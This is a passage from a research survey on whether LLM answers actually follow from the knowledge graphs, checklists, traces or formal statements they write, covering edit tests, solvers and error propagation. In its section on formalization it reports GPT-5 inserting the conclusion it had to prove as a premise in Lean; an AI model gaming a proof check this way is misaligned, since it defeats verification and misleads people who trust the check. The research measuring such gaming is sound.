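Some of the errors in these studies are differences in style, because a question can have several correct graphs. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents logic problems with 2 to 19 valid proofs each. In its introductory example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, her fingerprint or a security escort. If the gold graph contained only the PIN, a sound argument based on the escort would appear to have missing and invented steps. The models also made real errors. When a model couldn't find a valid proof, it seemed to make up intermediate conclusions to reach the target result.

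MuSiQue has one gold graph per question. Liu and colleagues allow for some variation by accepting similar wording and indirect paths, but their scores depend heavily on how they match the steps. The average share of steps recovered by the nine models was 0.836. It fell to 0.504 when they required much closer wording, and to 0.523 when they kept the same threshold but used a different model to compare the wording. Changing the comparison model barely changed the ranking of the nine models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single score.

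Extra steps are often harmless. In Liu and colleagues' labels, 447 of Claude's whole graphs had extra steps, and in 226 of these the additions did not make the rest of the graph worse. People disagree about what counts as an error. When two annotators independently marked mistakes in 40 of Rahmanian and colleagues' runs, their agreement (F1) was 0.94 for differences between the reasoning and the diagram but only 0.62 for flaws in the reasoning.

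A missing step can also be a matter of style. A model might put "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" in a single node and correctly answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba". The gold graph has two steps, so the model's graph would be marked as missing one. The model may have reasoned correctly, but a reader can't tell from the graph whether it identified Sam Nujoma as the first president, and has no separate node to correct if it didn't.

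## Whether the answer follows from the graph

Correcting a graph is only useful if the answer changes with it. Suppose a reader of the family puzzle learns that Ana is Ben's aunt, and changes (Ana, mother of, Ben) to (Ana, aunt of, Ben). Ben and Carla are full siblings and Carla is Dev's mother, so the answer should change from grandmother to great-aunt. A model that still answers "grandmother" must be using something other than the corrected graph, such as the original story.

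*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the answer depends on the written graph. To test it, researchers have to edit the graph and see whether the answer changes as it should. Reading the graph isn't enough, because a model can write a sound graph and reach the same answer without using it.

### Three ways to get from graph to answer

| Use of the graph | What produces the answer | What a correct-looking graph tells an inspector |
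|---|---|---|
| The model reads it beside the question | The model, from the graph, the text or memory | The model could have reached the answer this way |
| The prompt tells the model to obey it | The model, under instruction | The model should have reached the answer this way |
| A program computes the answer from it | A fixed procedure | The answer follows from the graph |

When the graph is only *context*, the model may or may not follow it. In the puzzle about response times, for example, GPT-4o chose the right option even though its graph lacked a fact that the answer required. Someone who checks such a graph therefore learns little about where the answer came from.

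A *grounding instruction* is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to use only the supplied facts. Wu and colleagues, for instance, tell the model to answer only from triples in the graph it has built. Some violations are easy to detect because the answer appears nowhere in the graph, but the model could also have recalled from memory an answer that does appear there.

Even the instruction's effect on accuracy is hard to measure. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compares strict and permissive prompts on 125 questions, using software to extract the answers from the replies. When the software used a fallback rule, the strict prompt appeared to lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Without that rule, it appeared to raise accuracy by 3.9 points on the same replies. Both results were statistically significant.

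With *graph as computation*, a fixed procedure computes the answer, or the confidence in it, from the graph. An inspector can repeat the calculation, and if the graph and the procedure are both correct, the answer must be correct. Liu and colleagues compared graph as computation with graph as context on MuSiQue, first with gold graphs and then with faulty ones, to see how wrong links affect each.

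### Edits with only one right consequence

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these editing tests. It covers 12 open models on tasks where the model writes a structure before it answers, and a fixed rule determines the correct answer from that structure. After any edit to the structure, there is therefore exactly one correct answer.

| Benchmark | Task | Structure | Edit |
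|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist of true/false items | Flip items |
| AVeriTeC | Check a factual claim | True/false answers to sub-questions | Flip answers |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | Query over the table | Change a column or operator |
| CRUXEval | Predict the output of a Python function | Trace of the variables' values, line by line | Change a value |

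If the model's structure was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the benchmark's own, and if the model's structure was right, they changed it to imply a different answer. They did not change the question.

In one RiceChem task, a student explains why each successive electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The checklist has eight items, such as whether the student notes that the fifth electron comes from a shell closer to the nucleus. The grade is the number of true items. Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true, which matched the benchmark's checklist, and gave a grade of 7.

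The researchers then changed one of the seven to false. They gave the model the same question and student answer, and started its reply for it with the edited checklist and the words "Final grade", so the model only had to supply a number. It wrote 6, as the edited checklist required.

Somov and colleagues use two main measures:

- **Agreement before the edit** is the share of tasks in which the model's first answer matches its own structure, as with seven true items and a grade of 7.
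- **Agreement before and after** is the share in which the first answer matches the original structure and the new answer also matches the edited one.

The silicon example counts towards both measures. If the model had written 7 again, the example would have counted only towards agreement before the edit. Let *C*(*m*) be the answer that the rule gives for structure *m*. Suppose the model writes structure *m* and answer *y*, then gives answer *y*′ after an edit changes *m* to *m*′. The first measure requires *y* = *C*(*m*), and the second also requires *y*′ = *C*(*m*′). The gap between the two is the share of tasks in which the model's answers matched its own structure but not the edited one.

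In the paper's example of a correction, Qwen-3 8B marked four items true for another student but gave a grade of 6. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, which had two true items, the model gave a 2. The correction worked, but the first grade didn't match the model's own checklist. The paper treats that checklist as worth 6 points, which appears to be a miscount.

### How often the answers followed the edits

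The table shows averages over the 12 models, calculated from the published results.

| Benchmark | Agreement before | Agreement after | Before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The paper reports an average gap of about 18 to 23 percentage points on every benchmark except TabFact. These averages are slightly lower than the ones above, apparently because they leave out the largest model.

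On TabFact, the models' answers matched their own queries only 29% of the time before the edit, so agreement could not fall much and the small gap is not a sign of faithfulness. The cases where a model's first answer matched its structure are more informative. In those cases, the model followed the edit about 75% of the time on TabFact, 72% on RiceChem, 65% on AVeriTeC and 49% on CRUXEval.

Even these figures overstate how often the models' verdicts follow from the structure on AVeriTeC. It has only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would match both the original and the edited structure a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B matched both in 26% of tasks and Qwen-3 8B in 31%.

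On CRUXEval, some of the most capable models followed the edits least. The largest, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its own trace in 74% of tasks, but its answers matched the trace both before and after the edit in only 16%. The much smaller Falcon 3 3B did so in 26%. An example from the paper suggests that capable models may work out the output from the code alone. A function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8, and the trace records the intermediate value as 4. If someone changes that value to 7, the answer should become 14, but a model that relies on the code may still answer 8.

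In ordinary use, such a model would be right to answer 8, because the 7 is false. Ignoring the structure protects the answer from the structure's mistakes, but it also prevents a person from changing the answer by editing the structure. On RiceChem, where the grade depends on adding up the checklist, larger models followed the edits better. Qwen-3 32B's answer matched the checklist both before and after the edit in 75% of tasks.

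Models also followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more reliably than edits that corrected a wrong one, most clearly on RiceChem and TabFact. This is discouraging, because a teacher or doctor who steps in will usually want to correct an error. But the researchers could make corrections only on questions where the model had got the structure wrong, and those questions were probably harder for it.

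### Instructions, training and tools

The ordinary prompt didn't mention that anyone might edit the structure, so Somov and colleagues tried stronger instructions. In the strongest, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even when it contradicted common sense.

They also tried *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to prefer one kind over the other. In each pair, one reply followed the edited structure and the other kept the original answer. The table shows agreement before and after the edit for the two models trained this way.

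| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Strongest instruction | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B | AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B | TabFact | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B | CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AVeriTeC | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TabFact | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
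| Llama 3.1 8B | CRUXEval | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The strongest instruction did not change the average score over the eight rows, while preference training raised it from 0.28 to 0.34. Instructions helped some other models, such as Qwen-3 32B, whose score on AVeriTeC rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

Training raised Qwen-3 8B's fact-checking accuracy on AVeriTeC from 63% to 92%, and the agreement between its verdicts and its own checklists from 72% to 93%. But its verdicts followed edits to the checklists no better than before, so the agreement rate alone would make the model look more faithful than it was.

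Passing the structure to a tool worked best. The model writes its checklist as before, then sends the list of true and false values to a program, whose result counts as the answer. The model can still send values that differ from those in the checklist. In a test of eight models, the gap fell below 0.03 in most cases. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma 2 2B with a gap of 0.26 and Falcon 3 3B with 0.18. Both probably had trouble writing the tool call correctly.

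The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives starting gaps of up to 0.63 for AVeriTeC in this test, but the largest in its main results is 0.41. The test also doesn't fully show why the models had failed to follow the edits, because a tool both spares the model the calculation and stops it from writing down an answer it reached another way. Somov and colleagues think that the calculation was the main obstacle overall, but that the stronger models were bypassing the traces on CRUXEval.

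Following the structure more closely did not make the answers more accurate.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy, model answers | Average accuracy, tool answers |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TabFact | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | 0.40 | 0.30 |

When the models answered for themselves, they could give the right answer despite a faulty structure, which the tool could not do. Some of the loss must also come from queries and tool calls that didn't work. Falcon 3 7B scored 56% on TabFact when it gave its own verdict but 20% with the tool, which is below the roughly 50% that guessing would score on these true-or-false questions.

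These results apply to knowledge graphs only by analogy, because the structures tested were checklists, queries and traces. All the models were open and are old by late 2026, and the researchers turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. A model that reasons at length might follow an edit more carefully, or it might be more likely to detect and reject an edit that contradicts the question.

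### The same test on reasoning graphs

Senatorov and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Breaking the Chain*, applied the edit test to the graphs their small models write. Normally a program computes the answer to their arithmetic problems from the graph. For this test, the model also stated its own answer after the graph, and the researchers then replaced a node or an operation. The table shows agreement before and after the edit, averaged over four models.

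| How the model learned to write graphs | iGSM | MATH | ProofWriter | GSM8k+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 2.1% | 1.7% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Training on worked graphs | 44.0% | 21.4% | 49.4% | 0% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 0% |

Training helped a lot on three of the benchmarks, but even the best-trained models followed the edits only about half the time. On iGSM, the accuracy of the stated and computed answers differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average, which would have given a false impression of how much the answers depended on the graphs.

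Memorised answers appear to explain the zeros for GSM8k+, the benchmark with redefined arithmetic operators. After both stages of training, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right value for 44.3% of the problems, but its stated answers were right for only 0.2%. For 42.0% of the problems, it gave the correct answer to the original version, directly after writing a graph that implied something else. It did this even though its training had rewarded answers that matched the graph.

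An inspector who read only those graphs would have found many of them correct, and the stated answers beneath them wrong.

### Letting a solver compute the answer

For logic problems, the program that computes the answer is often a *solver*, which works out what follows from a set of formal statements. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built *Logic-LM*, which has a language model translate each problem into formal statements, runs a solver on them, and translates the result back into words. They claimed that its reasoning is faithful as long as the translation into formal statements is correct.

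GPT-4 often failed to translate puzzles correctly into formulas. On AR-LSAT, a set of law school puzzles, only 32.6% of its translations ran, and those that ran gave the right answer 60% of the time. On another set of puzzles, it once confused "below" with "above" and put two people in the wrong order. Letting the model revise its translation after an error message raised the share that ran to 39.8%, but not the accuracy of those that did, because a formula that misstates the puzzle can still run without an error.

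When the solver couldn't run, Logic-LM fell back on an ordinary chain of thought, as it did for about two-thirds of its AR-LSAT answers. Anyone checking the answers needs to know which ones were produced this way. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this simply by labeling each answer as computed from the graph, partly computed from it, or produced from the model's memory.

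Newer systems put a knowledge graph between the text and the solver. In the system that Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLKG*, describe, Llama 3.3 70B works through a logic problem as follows:

1. It writes a graph in which rules and constraints are nodes, alongside people and things. "Each office has one computer" becomes a node with links to the offices and computers.
2. The system searches for the part of the graph that bears on the question, and the model removes irrelevant nodes.
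3. The model chooses one of three solvers to suit the problem.
4. It turns the remaining graph into code for that solver, with up to three attempts at repair if the code fails.

SymbolLKG scored 57.9% on AR-LSAT, against 43.0% for Logic-LM, but scored lower than Logic-LM on two of the other four benchmarks. The Logic-LM scores are identical to those Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023, so the comparison is between different models as well as different methods. For multi-hop questions about Wikipedia text, SymbolLKG uses no solver. The model answers with both the graph and the original paragraphs in front of it, so those answers don't necessarily follow from the graph.

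Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a solver guarantees that an argument is valid but not that its premises are true. If the graph wrongly listed Carla as Dev's full sister, a solver would prove that Ana is Dev's mother. In SymbolLKG the model also writes the code, so an inspector has to check the code against the graph as well as the graph against the text.

A model can even supply the conclusion as a premise. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems and prove the conclusions in Lean, a language whose software checks every proof. In one setup, the model first translated the premises, then wrote the proof, and was supposed to leave the premises unchanged in the second stage. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of those it added the statement it had to prove.

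A program can find such additions by comparing the premises from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to catch because they usually arose in the translation itself. In one problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When the models did everything in a single pass, Kim and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically distorted the premises to obtain a proof. The models usually reported that they couldn't prove the conclusion.

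### Right answers from wrong graphs

A correct final result doesn't show that the solver received the right problem. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reverses a "greater than" sign and the solver still reports that the conditions can all be true together, as it does for the correct version. Of the 950 language-model translations in the paper's test set, 260 produced the expected verdict, and so would pass a check of the verdict alone, but were not logically equivalent to the reference.

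The same thing happens with triples. In *GraphRAGProv*, El Amrani and Galárraga (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash turn passages into triples, each with the words that supposedly support it, and write a database query for each question. The database computes the answer and records which triples it used. The researchers tested this on 400 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and published several cases that went wrong.

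| Question | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the director of *Meesaya Murukku* from? | India (correct) | The cited word "Indian" describes the film, not the director |
| When did the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* cease operating? | 1986 (correct) | The query never establishes that Acornsoft published the game |
| When was Aldobrandino's father born? | No answer | The graph has two nodes for the father, and only one has his birth date |

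In the first case the graph contains an unsupported triple, and in the second the triples are sound but the query doesn't match the question. Someone checking the record can find both faults by tracing the answer back to the text, but only studies of human readers can show how often people do. The model had the expected answers available when it built the graphs and wrote the queries, which may be why it reached some of them without proper support. For the same reason, the 327 answered questions are weak evidence of how the system would do on new ones.

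Using a program can make errors in the graph easier to find, as with the missing answer about Aldobrandino's father. The graph contained both facts, so a model reading it might have guessed that the two nodes were the same man and given the date. The database returned nothing, which led the researchers to the split node.

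## When a mistake in the graph changes the answer

A single construction error can make the answer wrong, even though a graph with many errors can still give the right one. In the family puzzle, a mistake about the uncle who went fishing with Ben doesn't affect the answer, but listing Carla as Dev's full sister leads to the wrong conclusion that Ana is his mother. *Error propagation* is when a construction error changes later steps and eventually the answer.

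### A simple model of error propagation

A rough formula shows when a graph is worth the risk. Let *s* be the chance that the whole answer path is intact, *a* the accuracy if it is, and *b* the accuracy if it is not. Then

accuracy = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The answer path has four links, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the probability *s* that the whole path is intact is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The model answers correctly 90% of the time when the path is intact, and 75% of the time when it answers directly without a graph.

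| Method | *a* | *b* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, and the model can fall back on the text | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Graph, and the answer must come from it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.73 |
| No graph | | | 0.75 |

The graph is worth writing only if it has a fallback. The strict graph would need each link to be right about 95.5% of the time to match direct answering, while 93.1% is enough with the fallback.

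The difference *a* − *b* is how much the chance of a right answer falls when the answer path is broken, and how much it rises when the path is repaired. When a person repairs a broken path, the chance rises from 30% to 90% with the fallback and from zero to 90% with the strict graph. The strict graph therefore makes both the loss from a mistake and the gain from a correction 30 percentage points larger.

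Mistakes probably cluster, because one confusing passage can cause errors in several links. With the same 5% error rate per link, *s* could be as high as 0.95, if all the mistakes fall on the same questions, or as low as 0.80, if no question has more than one. The strict graph's accuracy would then be between 0.72 and 0.855, so whether it beats direct answering can depend on clustering alone. Clustering may also lower *b*, because the model may misread the same passage again when it falls back on the text.

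A second path to the answer helps a great deal. If the graph has two separate four-link paths, the chance that at least one is intact is 1 − (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.97, and even the strict graph reaches an accuracy of 0.87. If the two paths share their first link, accuracy falls to about 0.84. These figures assume that a broken path gives no answer. That is true of a missing link, but a wrong link can lead to a different answer, and the model or program then has to choose between the two.

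### Keeping or removing the answer path

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Arquimedes Canedo measured something close to *a* and *b*. The experiments used 125 questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Each question came with about 50 triples. The benchmark's database query identified those on the answer path, and the rest were true facts about nearby entities.

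One test, run on four of the six models, kept the answer path and replaced the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. Replacing all of them, about half of the graph, changed answer F1 by only +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031). The result was similar on the 48 questions that the models could not answer from memory. In other tests, reordering the triples made no measurable difference, and neither did adding more irrelevant ones, up to 200 in all.

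The models' citations did get slightly worse, with the share of cited facts that matched the supplied graph falling from 91.4% to 88.8%. A benchmark that scores only answers would not detect this drop.

In another test, Canedo replaced the whole graph, including the answer path, with the graph for a different question. The model received either the strict grounding instruction or a permissive one that let it add its own knowledge.

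| Graph in the prompt | F1, strict instruction | F1, permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |

In the formula, *b* is almost zero with the strict instruction and 0.231 with the permissive one. Nearly all of that 0.231 comes from the models' memory. With the wrong graph and the permissive instruction, F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they could not. For facts a model has never seen, such as a company's internal records, *b* would probably be close to zero with either instruction.

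Canedo attributes the near-zero strict score to models declining to answer. F1 gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same score, but a refusal at least shows the user that something is missing.

The wrong graph lowered scores mostly because it left out the right facts. Models that could answer freely scored 0.299 with no facts, not much above the 0.231 they scored with the wrong graph. The prompts also differed, so the graph may not account for the whole gap. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini did better with the wrong graph than with no facts. However, the substituted facts were about unrelated entities and seldom contradicted the right answer. A graph that gave the right person the wrong birthplace might mislead a model much more.

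### A retracted result about the grounding instruction

Canedo retracted an early finding from these experiments that graphs harm answers to longer questions, because the comparison was unfair. The models with a graph had the strict instruction, while those without one could use anything they had learned in training. In that comparison, F1 was 0.082 lower with a graph at three hops and 0.338 lower at four.

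When the prompt contained no facts, telling models to use only the supplied facts lowered their score from 0.299, when they could answer freely, to 0.035. When prompts with and without the graph both included this instruction, the graph raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. The gain at four hops was 0.147, but it could be due to chance because there were only 12 questions.

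Still, a graph can easily look helpful in the corrected comparison, because a model that may use only the supplied facts can hardly answer when there are none. With the permissive instruction, models scored 0.425 at four hops with a graph and 0.545 without one. The prompts in that comparison didn't match either, so it is unclear whether a graph can worsen a model's answers when the model is free to use its memory.

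The main limit of the experiments is that the models only read the graphs, which software built from the benchmark's reference queries. The experiments therefore don't measure how often a model would break the answer path while writing a graph. They also compare a complete path with no path, while a model's own graph will often be missing only one link in the path.

Some of the supplied graphs were faulty too. Of the 117 questions whose answers could have appeared in a graph, 25 had graphs that lacked at least one answer. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the software collected facts about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond instead of the poet. Such faults were more common in the graphs for longer questions, which also came from a different benchmark. The number of hops may therefore have little to do with why the gain shrank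 from one hop to four.

### Passing confidence from node to node

In Canedo's tests the graph was always context that the model read before answering. In the second stage of their study, Liu and colleagues also tested graph as computation. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the same MuSiQue questions and paragraphs as in the first stage, and compared three main methods:

- **Plain sampling.** The model writes ten chains of thought. The most common answer wins, and its share of the ten is the confidence.
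- **Graph as context.** The model also writes ten replies, but the prompt lists the sub-questions and links of a graph.
- **Sampled BN.** A program puts each sub-question to the model separately, passes the answers along the links, and calculates the probability of each final answer.

"BN" stands for Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each node depend on the nodes that link to it. For a final answer *y*, the formula is

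*P*(final answer = *y*) = Σ ∏ *P*(answer at a node | answers at the nodes linking to it).

The product multiplies the probabilities at all the nodes for one combination of answers. The sum adds these products over every combination that ends in *y*.

The MuSiQue question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" can be represented as a graph of three nodes in a row. At each node, the program queries the model ten times for every earlier answer that came up. The counts below are invented.

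| Node | Answer passed on from the previous node | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who was the first President of Namibia? | None | Nujoma 8, Pohamba 2 |
| 2. Who succeeded that person? | Nujoma | Pohamba 9, Geingob 1 |
| 2. Who succeeded that person? | Pohamba | Geingob 10 |
| 3. Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | Pohamba | Pohamba 10 |
| 3. Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | Geingob | Geingob 9, Pohamba 1 |

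Three combinations end in Pohamba, the right answer:

- Nujoma, Pohamba, Pohamba: 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72
- Nujoma, Geingob, Pohamba: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008
- Pohamba, Geingob, Pohamba: 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02

They add up to 0.748, which leaves 0.252 for Geingob. Most of that 0.252 comes from the two samples that wrongly named Pohamba as the first president. Geingob did succeed Pohamba, so node 2 answers its question correctly but passes the mistake on. The one sample at node 3 that returned to Pohamba shows that the model can recover, since its input still includes the original question and paragraphs.

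A wrong link can instead leave a question without information it needs. Llama's most common linking error is a shortcut, which here would connect node 1 directly to node 3 and omit the link from node 1 to node 2. The program would then prompt the model for that person's successor without specifying that the person was Nujoma.

### Results with correct graphs

Liu and colleagues first used gold graphs. They scored the answers and used *AUROC* to measure how well each method's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

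| Method | Exactly right | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.2% | 0.680 | 0.766 |
| Graph as context | 56.2% | 0.671 | 0.764 |
| Sampled BN | 56.8% | 0.691 | 0.795 |

Giving the model even a correct graph as context did not help. Using the graph for computation improved the ranking by more than chance would explain, but did not clearly improve the answers. Asking the model to state its own confidence worked worst, with an AUROC of at most 0.686.

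Sampled BN's advantage may not carry over to other cases. With Qwen3-32B, plain sampling ranked answers better, at 0.776 against 0.756. Plain sampling also did better for both models on 498 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. Where Sampled BN did better, the number of answers could explain some of the gain, since it drew about 41 per question and plain sampling drew ten.

Sampled BN was also overconfident, giving a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 on 11% of the questions. If ten samples agree, the program assigns their answer a probability of 1, although ten samples can't rule out a mistake. Adding one imaginary sample for each possible answer at the later nodes reduced the share of confident wrong answers to 7% and left accuracy unchanged.

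For inspecting the reasoning, the confidence at each node may be more useful than the confidence in the final answer. When the final answer was wrong, Liu and colleagues traced the error to the first wrong node whose incoming answers were all right. This was the node with the lowest confidence 70% of the time. Picking a node at random would find it roughly 40% of the time, given the lengths of the questions in MuSiQue. A reader with time to check only one step should therefore check the least certain one, at least when the graph's links are correct.

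### The same wrong links as context and as computation

To test the effect of wrong links, Liu and colleagues kept the gold sub-questions and replaced the gold links with those Llama had written in the first stage. They discarded graphs that a program couldn't run, such as those with loops. For 446 questions, Llama's graph was usable but its links differed from the gold links.

| Method | F1, gold links | F1, Llama's links | Change |
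|---|---|---|---|
| Graph as context | 0.622 | 0.620 | −0.002 |
| Sampled BN | 0.657 | 0.599 | −0.058 |

The program that passed answers along the links scored 3.5 points higher than the model that read the links as context when both used the gold links, but 2.1 points lower when both used Llama's. The model could work from the paragraphs instead, while the program had to follow whatever links it had. This is the clearest evidence that mistakes in a graph affect the answer more directly when the answer must be computed from the graph.

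With graph as context, the wrong links did little harm to the answers but made the model's confidence in them less reliable. AUROC fell by 2.5 points, slightly more than the 1.7-point drop for Sampled BN.

The overall loss was small because most of Llama's graphs had the right links. The 446 questions make up 18% of the benchmark, so a loss of 5.8 points on them lowers the average by about one point. But the test changed only the links. A model that writes the whole graph also leaves out steps and puts wrong answers in nodes, and in the first stage these errors were more common than wrong links.

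A wrong node may also have no effect on the final answer when the model writes that answer itself. When the models filled in the answers to fixed sub-questions, GPT-5 got at least one intermediate answer wrong but the final answer right in at least 172 of 2,417 graphs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in at least 142. The final answers in these graphs evidently didn't depend on the wrong nodes.

### Longer paths

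Sampled BN did worse on the longest questions, even with gold graphs.

| Hops | F1, plain sampling | F1, Sampled BN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.717 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.673 | 0.706 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.499 |

All the links were right, so wrong answers at the nodes must have caused much of the loss. The prompt required the model to treat earlier answers as given even if the paragraphs suggested otherwise. With a chain of thought, the model can notice a conflict at the third step and go back, but Sampled BN gives it no way to revise an earlier node.

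The number of facts does not fully explain the gap. Of the 405 four-hop questions, Sampled BN was 12.3 points behind on the 246 whose graphs are deeper or merge more than once. On the other 159, where separate lines of reasoning meet at a single step, it was less than one point behind (calculated from the published averages). The larger gap probably comes from having many steps in a row, since each one has to build on the last.

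Canedo found a similar loss when models answered one hop at a time. At each step, the model saw only the correct triples for that hop and the answer to the previous hop. F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the model saw the whole graph at once. The paper attributes the loss to the model no longer having an overview of the problem, but F1 would also fall if the model got an early hop wrong and relied on that answer in later steps.

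Missing facts add up in the same way. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) had a small language model extract family relations from stories, then used a trained network to work out the answer from the resulting graph. The model recovered about 71% of a story's true facts on average. If the omissions fell at random, a two-link path would be complete about half the time and a four-link path about a quarter of the time. The system also added the reverse of each triple, such as (Carla, child of, Ana) for (Ana, mother of, Carla). This lets the network follow links in either direction, but it doesn't restore facts the model missed, and it duplicates false ones.

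### Putting mistakes into graphs on purpose

Llama made the wrong links itself, so Liu and colleagues could not choose how many there were or where they appeared. Other researchers control both by damaging a graph on purpose, though some leave the path to the answer alone. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes seven kinds of noise, including reversed links, contradictory links and an extra link between two people on the path. The path always stays intact so that the right answer doesn't change. Such a test can show whether extra facts distract a model, which Canedo's irrelevant triples did not, but it cannot show what happens when a needed link is wrong.

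*Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) deleted links from ready-made graphs, and accuracy declined steadily as more of the supporting paths disappeared. The simple formula predicts this, because accuracy changes in proportion to *s* when *a* and *b* stay the same.

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, varied the number and position of mistakes. They started with graphs that GPT-4o mini had built from Wikipedia passages and tried to damage 10% to 50% of the triples. Some changes made a fact false or vague, such as changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris. Others removed a triple or a detail such as a year. The changes were either within two links of the entities in the question or anywhere in the graph.

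The researchers tested existing systems that search a graph for evidence, and these lost accuracy as the mistakes increased. They generally lost accuracy more slowly when the mistakes could fall anywhere in the graph, because fewer then landed on the path to the answer. The researchers' own system, CS-RAG, kept nearly the same F1 throughout.

CS-RAG turns to the original text when the graph is unclear. At each hop it scores the candidate triples, converts the scores to probabilities *p*, and calculates the effective number of candidates, 1/Σ*p*². Two candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.2, and two equally likely ones count as 2. On MuSiQue, if the number is above 1.5, the system stops following the graph at that hop and searches the passages instead. Even when it follows the graph, it gives the answering model the source passages, not the triples. A false triple can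 therefore send the search in the wrong direction, but it never appears in the final prompt as a fact.

Ma and colleagues also had five models of different strength build the graphs. The table compares CS-RAG with HippoRAG 2, one of the existing systems, on MuSiQue.

| Model that built the graph | F1, HippoRAG 2 | F1, CS-RAG | Hops that CS-RAG resolved in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.419 | 13.8% |
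| Qwen3-14B | 0.315 | 0.437 | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.378 | 0.444 | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.422 | 0.451 | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.431 | 0.456 | 46.9% |

With the weakest graph, CS-RAG relied on the text for about six hops in seven, so much of its stability comes from using the text instead of the graph. When a looser threshold made it use GPT-4o mini's graph for 80.9% of hops, its F1 on MuSiQue fell to 0.352. A stricter threshold reduced graph use to 25.6% of hops and raised F1 to 0.479. Using the graph less did not always help, though, since F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA was highest when CS-RAG used the graph for a little under half of the hops.

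The fallback helped more when the graph was worse. On HotpotQA, removing the check and the text search lowered F1 by 0.051 with GPT-4o mini's graph and by 0.078 with Qwen3-14B's. But people have less control over a system that seldom follows the graph, because correcting a triple may not change the answer if CS-RAG turns to the text at that hop.

These graphs cover many documents and serve as an index for searching them, so the results apply only by analogy to a small intermediate graph that a model writes for one question. The intermediate graph has an advantage because the passage it came from is usually still in the prompt.

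### Spare links and false shortcuts

A large graph can often lose links without harm. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a program that checks medical claims against a ready-made graph of 3.4 million concepts. When a claim connects two terms, the program finds the shortest path between them and scores the claim by the relations and concepts along that path.

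The researchers damaged this graph by deleting 20% of the links, deleting 20% of the nodes, or adding 20% false links. They report worse performance after deleting nodes or adding false links, but not after deleting links.

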